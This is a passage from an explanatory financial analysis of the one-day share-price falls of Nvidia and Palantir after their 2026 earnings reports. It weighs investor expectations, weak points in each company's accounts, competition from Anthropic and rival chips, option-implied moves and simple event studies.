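Nvidia's 1.8% fall is not far from the small average gain after a company beats forecasts. Palantir's fall is much harder to explain this way, because it lost 6.9% in one day, more than the average company lost over several days after missing forecasts. If expectations alone caused that fall, investors must have expected far better results than the consensus forecast.

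### Growth stocks

In *Earnings Surprises, Growth Expectations, and Stock Returns*, Skinner and Sloan (2002) compared growth stocks, whose prices are high because investors expect profits to grow quickly, with cheaper value stocks. Growth stocks were at least as likely to miss forecasts as to beat them, and their prices fell by an unusually large amount when they missed. These falls accounted for all of growth stocks' lower returns, which had long puzzled researchers. Skinner and Sloan concluded that investors had been too optimistic about growth stocks and corrected this when bad results arrived.

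Nvidia and Palantir are both growth stocks, and Palantir, the more expensive one, fell more. But both companies beat the consensus, so the finding applies to them only if investors' real expectations were higher, which is disputed. The evidence on expensive shares is also mixed. Kinney and his colleagues found no significant difference in how share prices reacted to surprises between companies with high and low price-to-earnings ratios.

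Skinner and Sloan's conclusion is closer to Williams's view than to the expectations view, because they thought growth stocks were systematically overpriced. In the toy example, investors are sometimes disappointed and sometimes pleased, but they don't overpay on average.

### Slow reactions

Investors don't always take in a company's results within a day. *Stock Returns, Aggregate Earnings Surprises, and Behavioral Finance* (Kothari, Lewellen and Warner, 2003) cites earlier studies of individual companies which found that prices take several quarters to reflect earnings news fully. Researchers call this slow movement "drift".

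*Revenue Surprises and Stock Returns* presents similar evidence for revenue. Companies with large revenue surprises had significant abnormal returns after the announcement, even when the researchers accounted for profit surprises. An abnormal return is the percentage change in a share's price minus the change expected from the market's move.

Drift is a problem for the simplest version of the expectations view, because if prices keep rising after good results, investors can't have priced in all of the good news beforehand, or even on the day. It also makes a one-day fall less informative, since the first reaction may be incomplete. But drift is an average over many companies, so it can't show whether the first reaction to Nvidia or Palantir was too weak or too strong.

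### How to test the explanation

The most serious problem with "already in the price" is that it can explain any outcome. Commentators could say that Nvidia's shares fell because the guidance didn't exceed investors' hopes, but if the shares had risen, they could have said that it did. Unless someone measured those hopes before the results, the explanation only restates that the shares fell.

Arya's estimate passes this test because he made it before the results. Nvidia's revenue was above the consensus but below his $83–84 billion, and the shares fell, as the expectations view predicts. This is the best evidence for that view in either company's case, but it covers only one quarter, and Arya was projecting Nvidia's record forward, not measuring what investors expected. His estimate was also for the quarter that had just ended, whereas King thought the guidance had disappointed investors.

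The timing of the fall fits this view less well. Disappointed investors could have sold within minutes of the announcement, but the shares fell by less than 1% in late trading, according to King, and by only 0.27% according to Invezz's *Nvidia delivers record revenue but stock falls on AI growth concerns*. The next day the shares rose before falling. Some investors may have needed time to study the results, but others may have sold for reasons unrelated to them.

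A better test would cover many companies over many quarters. Before each announcement, researchers would record the consensus forecast and a second, higher benchmark, such as the company's guidance plus the average size of its recent beats. They would measure the abnormal return on the next trading day. If the view is right, shares should usually fall when a result lands between the two numbers and usually rise when it exceeds both. If shares fall just as often when results exceed both, either the view is wrong or the higher benchmark poorly measures what investors expect.

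Researchers would have to update the benchmark regularly, because the size of a normal beat changes. For the third quarter of 2026, companies' profits were only 2.7% above forecasts, the narrowest margin in about four years, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). Even so, 84% of companies beat forecasts, and Citigroup strategists called the smaller beats a "new normal", according to MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026). Most companies would have disappointed an investor who still expected beats as large as those in the spring.

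Asking investors directly would be simpler. Bank of America already surveys fund managers every month and could ask what guidance they expect from Nvidia. Option prices are less useful here because they suggest how far traders expect a share to move, but not what result would please them.

In Palantir's case, no estimate like Arya's supports this explanation. The analysts DeFotis quotes compare the company's revenue with the consensus, and none gives a higher figure that investors had been hoping for. The main reason to think a 6% beat was too small is that the shares fell.

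## The view that investors saw weak points in each company

A company can beat the consensus forecast for total revenue and still disappoint investors in the part of the business they care about most. Commentators found several such weak points in Nvidia's and Palantir's results, and some blamed these for the falls in market value.

A weak point can explain a one-day fall only if investors learned of it that day, because they could have sold earlier if they already knew about it. An analyst's statement that a particular number changed their view of the company is better evidence than a journalist's explanation, although still not proof. Journalists have to explain a price change within hours, and they can always find something that looks bad in a long set of accounts.

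### Palantir's missing $10 million

Palantir's revenue from American businesses, which it calls US commercial revenue, was $595 million. That was below the consensus estimate of $605 million from the data service StreetAccount, according to Star-Telegram. Investors watch US commercial revenue closely because it is growing faster than the company's other revenue. It rose 133% in a year, compared with 84% for revenue from the US government.

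Investors first learned of the shortfall on the evening of 4 May, and several commentators blamed it for the fall. Bloomberg was one, according to Oninvest's *Palantir posted its fastest revenue growth rate in 6 years*. The broker XTB (2026) was another, calling the figure "a moderate disappointment" when the shares were down about 3%.

Others saw no problem. BNN Bloomberg's *Palantir lifts annual revenue forecast on robust U.S. government demand* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the 133% growth without mentioning a shortfall. In a summary that DeFotis quotes, the bank RBC wrote that Palantir's commercial and government segments had both beaten estimates. RBC's commercial segment included customers in all countries, so RBC could be right even though the American part fell short.

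The $10 million shortfall was less than 2% of expected US commercial revenue, and Palantir's total revenue beat the consensus by about nine times as much. But the shortfall meant that US commercial growth slowed. It had been 137% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Quartz (2026). The $605 million that analysts expected would have kept it at 137%, but it fell by four percentage points.

Palantir said the weakness came from a customer programme that had moved to the US government side of its books, DeFotis reports. She doesn't say how large the programme was. If it brought in $10 million during the quarter, it would account for the whole shortfall:

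| | As reported | With $10 million moved back |
|---|---|---|
| US commercial revenue | $595 million, up 133% | $605 million, up 137% |
| US government revenue | $687 million, up 84% | $677 million, up 81% |
| Total US revenue | $1,282 million, up 104% | $1,282 million, up 104% |

Palantir had an obvious reason to offer a harmless explanation, but this one is easy to believe because the amount is so small. Government revenue would still have grown much faster than the previous quarter's 66%, and total US revenue would have been the same, so an investor who accepted the explanation had little left to worry about.

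Suppose an investor rejected it and assumed that Palantir's revenue would be $10 million lower every quarter, or $40 million lower a year. The shares traded at 62 times revenue after the fall, so at that ratio the company would be worth about $2.5 billion less. Palantir lost $24.3 billion. The shortfall could explain the rest of the loss only if investors took it as a sign that growth would be slower for years.

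Despite the shortfall, Palantir raised its forecast of US commercial revenue for 2026 to more than $3.224 billion. To reach that total, quarterly revenue has to grow from $595 million in the first quarter by about 21% in each of the next three, up from 17% growth in the first. Investors who sold because of the shortfall therefore had to doubt the new forecast too. Some may have, because it requires growth to speed up just after a quarter in which it slowed, which makes it a little less convincing.

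The shares' moves that evening are hard to interpret. They rose 1.3% in late trading and then fell more than 2%, according to Oninvest. Most of the 6.9% fall came the next day, when the shortfall was already known. Few people trade in the evening, so the delay isn't strong evidence against this explanation.

### Slower growth in contracts

Palantir's total contract value, the full value of the contracts it signed in the period, was $2.41 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Most of this value becomes revenue later. It was 61% higher than a year earlier, but year-over-year growth had been 138% in the previous quarter.

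Contract value is a very uneven measure, so a drop this steep doesn't necessarily mean that the business is collapsing. A company might sign $400 million of new four-year contracts every quarter, and in one quarter also sign a single eight-year contract worth $1.6 billion. Its contract value would jump from $400 million to $2 billion, then fall 80% the next quarter. Its revenue would not fall, since each ordinary quarter's contracts add $25 million to quarterly revenue and the unusual quarter's add $75 million.

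Growth in contract value also depends on when customers sign. Palantir won a contract of up to $300 million with the US Department of Agriculture this spring. BNN Bloomberg dates it to April, just after the quarter ended, whereas Star-Telegram places it within the quarter. If Palantir signed it in April, signing in March instead might have raised growth in contract value from 61% to 81%. If the first-quarter figure already includes the full $300 million, growth without it would have been 41%.

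Part of the slowdown in Palantir's contract growth came from a higher year-earlier figure. Quartz reported that contract value rose 151% to nearly $3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so it must have been less than $1.2 billion a year before. The first quarter of 2026, at $2.41 billion, was compared with about $1.5 billion. Compared with the lower figure, it would have shown growth of more than 100%. However, $2.41 billion was also less than Palantir had signed in the third quarter of 2025.

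Comparing new contracts with current revenue is more useful. Palantir signed $1.48 of contracts for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.70 a year earlier. A ratio above one means the company is adding to the work it has yet to deliver, so that backlog was still growing, but more slowly relative to the company's size.

Palantir's US commercial business has the same pattern. SiliconANGLE's *Palantir beats earnings expectations, raises full-year guidance as US revenue doubles* (2026) gives its remaining deal value, the contracted revenue not yet recorded, as $4.92 billion. That was up 112%, but revenue from the same customers grew by 133%. At the quarter's rate of revenue, the remaining contracts would last a little over eight quarters, down from about nine a year earlier.

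*Palantir Q1 FY 2026 Revenue Beats Estimates, US Demand Drives Outlook Raise* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) puts new US commercial contracts at $1.2 billion for the quarter and $4.7 billion for the past 12 months. The latest quarter was about average for the year, even though revenue had more than doubled. Contracts at that level are enough for 2026, because if Palantir meets its guidance by growing at a steady rate, US commercial revenue will still be only about $1.04 billion in the last quarter. But revenue can't stay above the value of new contracts for long, so Palantir would need to sign a good deal more to keep growing in 2027. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told CNBC that he expected the whole US business to double again in 2027.

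This is a better reason for concern than the missing $10 million, and the figures were new on the day. There is less sign that it moved the price. Neither the Reuters story nor the analysts DeFotis quotes mention slower growth in contract value. (Some analysts did worry about slower growth in US commercial contracts in November, according to MarketWatch's *Here's why Palantir's stock is down despite a 'bombastic' quarter* (2026).)

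### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, sell AI to many of the businesses that Palantir wants as customers. AllMind AI's *Palantir Had Another Powerhouse Quarter. Its Stock Slid Anyway*, an automated summary of a news story, lists rising competition from the two companies as one reason Palantir's shares fell, along with the US commercial shortfall and the high share price.

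The fear is that businesses will no longer need Palantir as an intermediary between them and AI companies. Palantir's main product for businesses, Foundry, often takes a long time to set up and usually requires Palantir's own consultants, according to TheStreet Pro. In April, Anthropic launched Managed Agents, a cloud service that lets companies run AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. If a company can do the same work with a cheaper service that it sets up itself, Palantir loses the customer or has to charge less.

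Investors had reacted to this threat a month before the results. Michael Burry, an investor betting against Palantir, wrote that Anthropic was "eating Palantir's lunch". TheStreet Pro reports that Palantir's shares lost 6.2% on 8 April and were down another 7% on 9 April. The combined fall was almost twice that of 5 May.

Burry used data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, to say that Anthropic was capturing 73% of all new enterprise spending. Quartz describes the data more narrowly. Nearly a quarter of Ramp's customers were paying Anthropic, up from one in 25 a year earlier, and about seven in ten companies choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI for the first time chose Anthropic. If the 73% comes from that last figure, it measures Anthropic's success against OpenAI and doesn't show whether customers were leaving Palantir. The data also gives Palantir's shareholders little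 reason to fear OpenAI, since most of those first-time buyers chose its rival.

On 4 May, the day of Palantir's results, Anthropic announced a new company with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes how its engineers would help the new firm build custom systems for mid-sized businesses and support them over the long term. This is close to what Palantir does, including the labour-intensive approach that Burry had criticised. Anthropic's use of that approach suggests that many businesses need help to put a model to use.

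But this news came too early to explain the fall well. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture with Wall Street* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which *Fortune* published at 10:37 that morning, described the venture as a competitor to the large consulting firms. Investors had most of the trading day to sell Palantir, but its shares closed up 1.36%.

The competition argument is stronger when combined with the shortfall. Investors had feared since April that Anthropic would take Palantir's business customers, and on 4 May they learned that US commercial revenue was slightly below expectations. The $10 million miss could have mattered so much because it seemed to confirm their fear. But this would mean investors ignored the company's explanation of the miss.

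Palantir's accounts give little support for the claim that customers were switching to Anthropic. If they were, existing customers should have been spending less. Hinchcliffe reports net dollar retention of 150%, which means customers from a year earlier had increased their spending by half on average. Palantir also had 615 US commercial customers, 42% more than a year before. Neither number rules out losing customers later, because large companies are usually slow to replace software their staff use every day, even when something cheaper appears.

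Anthropic was in a weaker position in government work. Quartz reported in April that the Trump administration had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon over safety limits on autonomous weapons, so federal contractors had to stop using Claude. Palantir had to remove the model from Maven, its system for military commanders, and rebuild parts of the software. The designation kept a rival away from Palantir's largest group of customers, but it also showed that Palantir had relied on that rival's model for one of its best-known products.

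### Palantir's answer

Palantir's management argues that an AI model is only one part of what a large organisation needs. When an agent orders parts or approves an insurance claim, someone has to know who authorised it, what it cost and whether the result can be trusted. Palantir's software tracks this with what the company calls an ontology, a map of the customer's data and operations that also controls who may do what. Management told investors that as models become cheaper, customers use more agents and need more of this control.

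On that argument, cheaper models help Palantir because they reduce what it pays a supplier. Hinchcliffe accepts much of it. He thinks Palantir competes less with model developers than with Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce, which also want to manage the agents that companies use. His employer, Futurum, sells research and advice to technology companies, so it has some reason to avoid criticizing them. The argument also assumes that model developers won't build good controls of their own, but Managed Agents was a step toward building them.

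Competition from Anthropic and OpenAI explains the fall on 5 May less well than the headlines suggested. None of the analysts DeFotis quotes blames either company. The fear of competition was also old, since Burry had warned about Anthropic in April, when he already had a large bet against the shares. The newest fact behind that fear had been public for hours before the fall, and the shares had risen after it came out.

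### Seventy salespeople

Jefferies, an investment bank, thought that Palantir's small sales force might help the company charge high prices but could also limit how quickly it won a wider range of customers. The bank's analysts noted that Palantir was doubling its US business with what management called "functionally a nonexistent sales force". Karp had mentioned about 70 salespeople, of whom only seven "really sell".

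Palantir closed 206 contracts worth at least $1 million in the quarter, or about three for each of the 70. A company that sells mainly to large organisations can rely on engineers and executives to make sales for a while. That approach is harder to use with thousands of medium-sized businesses, the customers Anthropic's new venture was created to serve.

Hinchcliffe raises a similar question about the work that follows a sale, asking whether Palantir can deliver its software quickly enough to meet the demand it describes. This concern is almost the opposite of the fear of competition, which is that customers don't want enough of Palantir's software. The rise in spending by existing customers and in contracts still to be delivered fits a shortage of capacity better than weak demand.

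Hiring would help, but it would add to Palantir's expenses. David Glazer, the chief financial officer, said on the results call that expenses would rise in 2026 as the company invested in its product and "the most elite technical talent", according to BNN Bloomberg. Palantir has allowed for this in its guidance. Adjusted operating income, which is profit from the business before certain costs such as pay in shares, was 60% of revenue in the first quarter. The full-year figures that SiliconANGLE gives imply about 57% for the second half.

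Neither point was new. Glazer was repeating an earlier warning, and Jefferies wrote that management had "again" emphasised its tiny sales force. RBC found the forecast margin for the year in line with the consensus. Jefferies listed the sales force as something to watch, not as a reason for the fall. A reader could easily mistake it for a reason because DeFotis put the comment in an article about why the shares were down.

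### Rival chips for Nvidia

Nvidia's results had no obvious equivalent of Palantir's shortfall, and commentators pointed instead to competition. Nvidia sells AI accelerators, which are chips that do many calculations at once. King wrote on the night of the results that the company was facing the first major challenges to its dominance.

Some competitors sell chips to the same customers. AMD makes rival accelerators, and Broadcom helps other companies design chips of their own. A more unusual threat comes from Nvidia's biggest customers. A company that runs the same kind of AI work on hundreds of thousands of chips can save money with a chip designed for that work, even if the chip is less flexible than Nvidia's. Roytburg listed the main efforts a few hours before the results:

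| Customer | Its own chips | What was public before 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Google sold access to other companies and had signed a multi-gigawatt deal with Anthropic |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | Released in late 2025; Amazon said customers could save 30–40% compared with Nvidia |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | Unveiled in January 2026 and in use in its data centres |
| Meta | Four generations of AI processors | Announced in March 2026 |

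Meta had also agreed in April to buy millions of Amazon's central processors, which compete with Nvidia's Vera. Amazon's share price came close to a record on the day of the announcement.

These chips can hurt Nvidia even if its customers keep buying from it, because a customer with a usable alternative can ask for a lower price. Competition could therefore cause Nvidia to sell fewer chips or earn less on each one.

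Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing chips rose 18% in three months and 77% in a year, to $60.4 billion. Total data-centre revenue grew faster, by 92% in a year, because networking revenue tripled to $14.8 billion. A 77% rise on that scale hardly suggests that customers were leaving, though investors could see the slower growth in chips as a weak point. King also reports that Nvidia had more orders than it could fill.

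### What a 75% margin shows

Investors look at Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to see whether the company is earning less on each chip. Nvidia's revenue was $81.6 billion and its products cost $20.4 billion to make, after small adjustments, so the margin was 75.0%, above the 74.5% analysts had expected.

Roytburg's headline called Nvidia's margin the number that would "actually move" the shares. She quoted a preview from CoinDCX, a cryptocurrency exchange, which said a margin below 74.5% would be "the single most bearish data point" in the earnings report. The margin came in above that and matched Nvidia's own forecast, so bad news about the margin doesn't explain why the shares fell.

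Even a small price cut would have visibly lowered Nvidia's margin. If Nvidia had charged 2% less for everything while its costs stayed the same, its revenue would have been about $80 billion and its margin 74.5%. A 5% cut would have lowered the margin to 73.7%. So average prices probably fell by no more than a percent or two, unless production costs also fell.

This evidence has limits. Customers often agree prices well before Nvidia delivers the chips, so the margin partly reflects deals from earlier months. It is also an average, so full-price sales to other customers could hide discounts for one large customer. But Nvidia forecast a 75.0% margin again for the next quarter, plus or minus half a percentage point, and expected operating costs to grow about as fast as revenue. Its management didn't expect rivals to force prices down before the end of July.

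The comparison with the previous year is a less informative guide to Nvidia's power over customers. Gross margin rose by 14 percentage points from 60.8%, mostly because the earlier figure included a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips, a model Nvidia had designed for China. Without the charge, the earlier margin would have been about 71%.

All the rival chips were public before 20 May, and the only new evidence about their effect, Nvidia's margin and forecast, was reassuring. Investors had already had months to react to the competition and had no particular reason to do so on 21 May. King mentions competition directly after saying that the outlook disappointed investors, but he quotes no analyst who blames it for the fall. Competition could still have contributed to Nvidia's slow start to the year, when its shares rose less than those of most large chipmakers.

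### No computing revenue from China

In its guidance of $91 billion, Nvidia assumed that it would sell no data-centre computing chips to China in the quarter to July. The assumption did not cover other products, such as networking equipment.

Nvidia wasn't confident enough about sales to Chinese companies to include them in its forecast. This probably disappointed investors who had bought the shares in mid-May on reports that the US government had approved such sales. The H20 charge helps to explain Nvidia's caution, because the company had already lost billions on chips for China after the US government restricted exports.

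However, because Nvidia's forecast assumes no sales of these chips to China, any such sales would raise revenue above the forecast, other things being equal. Investors should therefore prefer it to a $91 billion forecast that depends on a government's permission.

The China assumption is therefore one reason the guidance was lower than some people hoped, rather than a separate weakness. Including sales to China would have raised the forecast to the highest analyst's estimate of $96 billion only if those sales were worth $5 billion. Nvidia published the assumption that evening, but doubts about its sales to China were old. King's report on the market's reaction doesn't mention China.

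### Why Nvidia had two profit figures

Nvidia reported a net income of $58.3 billion under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules, and an adjusted net income of $45.5 billion. Most of the difference was the gain on its stakes in other companies, which accounting rules generally require Nvidia to count as profit even if it hasn't sold the shares. NVIDIA shows how it gets from one figure to the other:

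| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net income under GAAP | 58,321 |
| Remove gains on shares in other companies | −15,936 |
| Add back acquisition costs and other small items | +273 |
| Remove the tax on these items | +2,890 |
| Adjusted net income | 45,548 |

The tax line is positive because the gains had increased Nvidia's tax expense. If the gains don't count, the tax on them shouldn't either.

The gains made growth look faster than it was in Nvidia's main business. GAAP net income was up 211% on a year earlier, and the adjusted figure was up 139%. They had also nearly tripled from $5.5 billion in the previous quarter. Nvidia can't count on gains like these every quarter, and it would have to record losses if the shares fell. It had more at stake than before: its holdings of public and private companies' securities had grown from $35 billion in January to nearly $74 billion in April, partly because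 it had bought more. (Some of the companies it invests in are also its customers, which raises a separate question about how lasting their demand is.)

An investor could reasonably call the $58.3 billion flattering. But the gains can't have produced Nvidia's earnings beat, because analysts' forecast of $1.77 per share is comparable with adjusted earnings of $1.87, which exclude the gains. The gains also shouldn't have changed the company's value much, since after tax they made it richer by only about 0.25% of its market value.

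The size of the gains was new on 20 May, though such gains had been reported separately before. King doesn't give either profit figure when he explains investors' disappointment. The gains could have caused the fall only if investors were pleased by the larger profit figure in the evening and didn't notice the smaller one until the next day, but both were in the summary at the top of the press release.

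### New categories for data-centre customers

Nvidia also changed how it reports revenue. It had divided data-centre revenue by product, into computing and networking. It now planned to divide it by customer:

- **Hyperscale** covers public cloud companies and the world's largest consumer internet companies.
- **ACIE** stands for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise. It covers specialised AI data centres and those of other businesses, in many industries and countries.

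Everything outside data centres went into a third category called Edge Computing, which brought in $6.4 billion.

Investors are often suspicious when a company changes its reporting categories, because the new ones can hide a part of the business that is doing badly. Nvidia's old categories showed that computing revenue had grown by 77% and networking revenue by 199%. If Nvidia stopped publishing that split, investors would find it harder to tell whether rival chips were slowing sales of its own, since rapid growth in networking could offset weaker growth in computing.

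The new split should also make it easier to see whether Nvidia is losing business to its customers' own chips. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are the customers building the most important rival chips, and they belong in the Hyperscale category. If they start to replace Nvidia's products, revenue in that category should slow first. This makes it unlikely that Nvidia chose the categories to hide that problem.

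The change was new that day, and the press release still reported the quarter's computing and networking revenue, so investors had not yet lost any information. King's story does not mention the new categories.

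## The view that the falls were ordinary and only the companies were large

The falls may have been ordinary moves after earnings, rather than a reaction to a share price that was too high, results below investors' private hopes or a weak point in the accounts. Shares in both companies usually jump or drop after results, and if these two falls were of normal size, the $120 billion mostly reflects how much Nvidia is worth. A fall far larger than traders had prepared for, or than earlier ones, would count against this view.

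### How to read an implied move

An option is a contract that lets its owner trade a share at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. A call is an option to buy, so it gains value when the share price rises, and a put is an option to sell. A straddle combines a call and a put at a strike close to the current share price, and its buyer makes money if the price moves far enough in either direction.

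The further traders expect a share to move, the more they will pay for a straddle. Barchart's *Option Volatility And Earnings Report For May 4* (2026) gives a simple recipe for turning that price into an implied move: take the options that expire soonest after the results and add the price of the call to the price of the put. Sosnick (2020), in *Use Your IBKR Trader Workstation to See What the Options Market Thinks*, works through an example for Royal Bank of Canada, a few days before its results:

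1. A call and a put with a strike of $97.50 cost $2.415 together.
2. The shares traded at about $97.405, so anyone using the put immediately would have gained 9.5 cents. Without that amount, the pair cost $2.32.
3. $2.32 ÷ $97.405 = 2.4%, the implied move.

An implied move covers both rises and falls, and the actual change can exceed it. In the week before Palantir's results, Barchart compared 35 companies' share-price changes with their implied moves. Twenty-three stayed within the implied range and 12 went beyond it.

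### Nvidia moved much less than options implied

The day before Nvidia's results, Reuters' *Nvidia shares set for $350 billion price swing after earnings, options show* reported that options implied a move of 6.5%, or about $355 billion of market value. The figure came from ORATS, an options analytics firm. Nvidia then lost $96 billion, about 27% of the implied swing.

Estimates of the implied move also varied. A strategist quoted in Benzinga's *Nvidia options traders bet on a big move as earnings loom* put it at about 5.5%, while the newsletter schaeffers, in *Special Mid-Week Look*, gave 12.2% and called it "really really steep". Nvidia's fall was less than a third of the lower estimate.

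A change that small isn't very unusual either. Five of the 35 companies on Barchart's list moved by an even smaller fraction of what options had implied. Amazon, for example, rose 1.3% when options had implied a move of 7.3%. If Nvidia's reactions followed a bell curve with an average size of 6.5%, about one report in six would be followed by a change of 1.8% or less.

The evidence that option traders were complacent is thin. Matt Amberson, the founder of ORATS, said investors had "become complacent about AI/capex", meaning capital spending on AI, and Reuters compared the 6.5% move priced into options with Nvidia's higher past average of 7.6%. But a few very large gains raise that average, including rises listed by Options AI of 24.4% after the May 2023 results and 16.4% after those of February 2024. Over the eight reports before May 2026, the average move was only 4.7%, so traders were paying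 for a bigger move than Nvidia had recently been making.

### Why the estimates for Palantir differ

Estimates of Palantir's implied move ranged from about 8% to 12%. Barchart's *Palantir's Commercial Momentum Meets a Valuation That Still Assumes Near-Perfection* (2026) gave 8.35%, and CMC Markets' *The week ahead* (2026) gave 8.4%. Barchart's weekly list gave 9.8%. Horner's *Palantir Stock Shakes Off Big Tech Weakness Ahead of Earnings* (2026) reported 11%, and Schwab Network's *Options Corner* (2026) gave 12%.

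Some of the gap probably comes from different methods of calculation. tastylive's *Calculating Expected Move* recommends multiplying the price of the straddle by 85%. On a bell curve, about half of all moves are smaller than the result. Barchart's weekly list used the whole price. Taking 85% of its 9.8% figure gives 8.3%, almost exactly the lower figure that Barchart published elsewhere.

The expiry date matters as well. An option that lasts beyond the day after results also pays out if the share moves on the following days, so it costs more. Suppose traders expect a typical move of 10% on the results day and 3.3% on each of four ordinary days. Moves on different days partly cancel out, so the way to combine them is to add their squares and take the square root:

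√(10² + 4 × 3.3²) = 12.0%

Two people who agree about the results could therefore publish 10% and 12%. ORATS's *Is NVDA Earnings Volatility Underpriced?* (2026) describes how the firm removes the effect of ordinary days by comparing options that cover the results with longer-dated ones. When traders are nervous about the market in general, this method makes the results seem to add less. Leung and Santoli's *Accounting for Earnings Announcements in the Pricing of Equity Options* (2014) makes a similar separation using a mathematical model in which the share price makes one extra random jump on the announcement date.

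Palantir's 6.9% fall was smaller than every estimate of the implied move, at between 58% and 83% of it. At the 9.8% estimate, traders had prepared for a swing of about $34 billion in Palantir's market value, and the company lost $24 billion. Together with Nvidia's $355 billion, the possible swing was almost $390 billion, more than three times the total in Williams's column.

### A simple event study

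Option prices show what traders expected from a results day. An event study measures how unusual a share's move was by comparing its abnormal return with its usual daily variation.

The simplest way to calculate a share's abnormal return is to assume that the share would otherwise have moved with the market. The S&P 500 rose 58.47 points to 7,259.22 on 5 May (Associated Press, *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 5/5/2026*, 2026) and 12.75 points to 7,445.72 on 21 May (Associated Press, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 5/21/2026*, 2026).

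Option prices are again a convenient source for the usual variation. Data services publish implied volatility, the typical size of a share's price changes expressed as a yearly percentage. Dividing it by 16 gives a daily figure, because a year has about 252 trading days and the square root of 252 is close to 16. AlphaQuery's *Palantir Technologies Inc. (PLTR)* (2026) lists 53.45% for Palantir on 6 May, and AlphaQuery's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026) lists 43.55% for Nvidia on 1 May.

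| | Palantir, 5 May | Nvidia, 21 May |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price | −6.93% | −1.77% |
| Change in S&P 500 | +0.81% | +0.17% |
| Abnormal return | −7.74% | −1.94% |
| Usual daily variation | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Abnormal return ÷ usual variation | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Nvidia's fall was well within its normal daily range. If daily price changes followed a bell curve, nearly half of all days would bring a bigger change. Palantir's fall was much rarer. On the same assumption, a change that large would happen about five times a year.

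The daily figures are a little too high because they come from options that also covered results days. If Nvidia's true daily variation was 2%, its abnormal return was about the size of a typical daily change, which is still unremarkable. Palantir's figure looks sound, since Options Analysis Suite's *Palantir Technologies Inc. (PLTR) Probability Analysis* gives a volatility of 56.5% based on actual price changes over 20 days, or 3.5% a day.

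Both shares usually move more than the market, and a more careful study would adjust for this using beta. A share with a beta of 2 tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%. In the autumn, Google Finance's *Palantir Technologies Inc* listed a beta of 1.60, and its *NVIDIA Corp* listed 2.22. With these betas, the abnormal returns grow to −8.2% for Palantir and −2.1% for Nvidia.

Adjusting for the market's movement makes the losses larger. By the simple method in the table, they were $27 billion and $105 billion, or $132 billion together, which is more than the figure Williams used.

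Both companies' shares had also fallen further when there were no new results. Nvidia's fell 4.4% on 15 May, according to StatMuse's closing prices. That was a loss of about $252 billion, more than twice the column's total for both companies. According to Stock Alarm's *Palantir Technologies Inc* (2026), Palantir's fell 11.5%, from $165.70 to $146.59, in the last three trading days of January, just before a quarterly report. That was a loss of roughly $46 billion.

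Nvidia's shares are not always so volatile. Stock Alarm (2026) shows no fall larger than 0.3% in the ten trading days to 16 April. A $96 billion loss that was unremarkable in mid-May would have stood out in early April.

### Oil, bond yields and other chipmakers

Palantir's shares fell on 5 May, a day when lower oil prices and bond yields were helping share prices generally. The war with Iran had pushed Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, from about $70 a barrel to more than $115. Brent fell 4% that day to $109.87 as a ceasefire held, according to CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street rallies as profits keep topping expectations* (2026). The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 4.45% to 4.42%.

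When Palantir reported, the PHLX index of semiconductor companies rose 4.2% to a record, according to Reuters' *S&P 500 and Nasdaq notch records as AI chip stocks surge* (2026). Intel gained 13% after news that Apple might use its factories. Nvidia fell 1% that day, trailing the index by more than five percentage points, so it did worse against other chipmakers than it did after its own results, when it trailed by only three.

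Prices swung more on 21 May. Shares opened lower after Reuters reported that Iran's leader wanted to keep the country's enriched uranium, according to Briefing.com's *Stocks navigate choppy session as oil prices swing* (2026). Shares began to rise soon after midday on reports of a possible peace agreement. Brent, which had reached $109 in the morning, settled below $103.

Rising bond yields can't explain much of Nvidia's 1.8% fall. They usually hurt shares like Nvidia's, because investors pay less for distant profits when safe bonds earn more, but the ten-year yield ended the day only 0.01 percentage points higher, at 4.59%. A rise that small lowers today's value of a dollar due in ten years by about 0.1%.

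The timing also doesn't suggest that Nvidia was following the market. *US stocks slip after oil prices rise and Nvidia's latest profit report* (Choe, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares were down 1.4% at midday, when the S&P 500 was down 0.3%. The index then recovered and finished higher. Nvidia's shares also recovered a little, but ended lower than at midday.

Other chipmakers' shares rose again, and the PHLX index gained 1.3%. In Seoul, hours after Nvidia's results, shares in its partner SK Hynix jumped 11.2%. Samsung's rose 8.5%, although that was after it averted a strike. If Nvidia's results had worried investors about demand for AI, these shares should have fallen too.

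Some analysts told Choe that investors were simply taking profits, since Nvidia's shares had gained nearly 70% in a year. But many owners also had gains to take the week before, so profit-taking doesn't explain why the shares fell on that Thursday.

### Dollars and percentages

A 1.8% fall cost Nvidia $96 billion. The same percentage fall would have cost Palantir about $6 billion at its 4 May market value. If Nvidia's shares had fallen by Palantir's 6.9%, the loss would have been about $375 billion, more than Palantir was worth.

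Just before Nvidia's results, ORATS (2026) warned that a huge dollar figure can distract from the more useful question of how a move compares with the company's past moves. Reuters noted that a $350 billion swing would exceed the market value of about 90% of the companies in the S&P 500. A swing of that size was smaller than Nvidia's average reaction to earnings over the previous few years.

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss that any company had suffered. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a capable AI model that it said was cheap to train, and investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips.

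Nvidia's loss in May 2026 was about a sixth of the earlier 17% fall in dollars, but only about a tenth in percentage terms. The ratios differ because Nvidia's market value had grown by more than half between the two falls, so each percentage point was worth more dollars. A 17% fall from the price on 20 May 2026 would have erased about $920 billion. As long as Nvidia keeps growing, journalists will be able to report record dollar losses on days when its shares fall by a fairly ordinary percentage.

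### Past reactions to results

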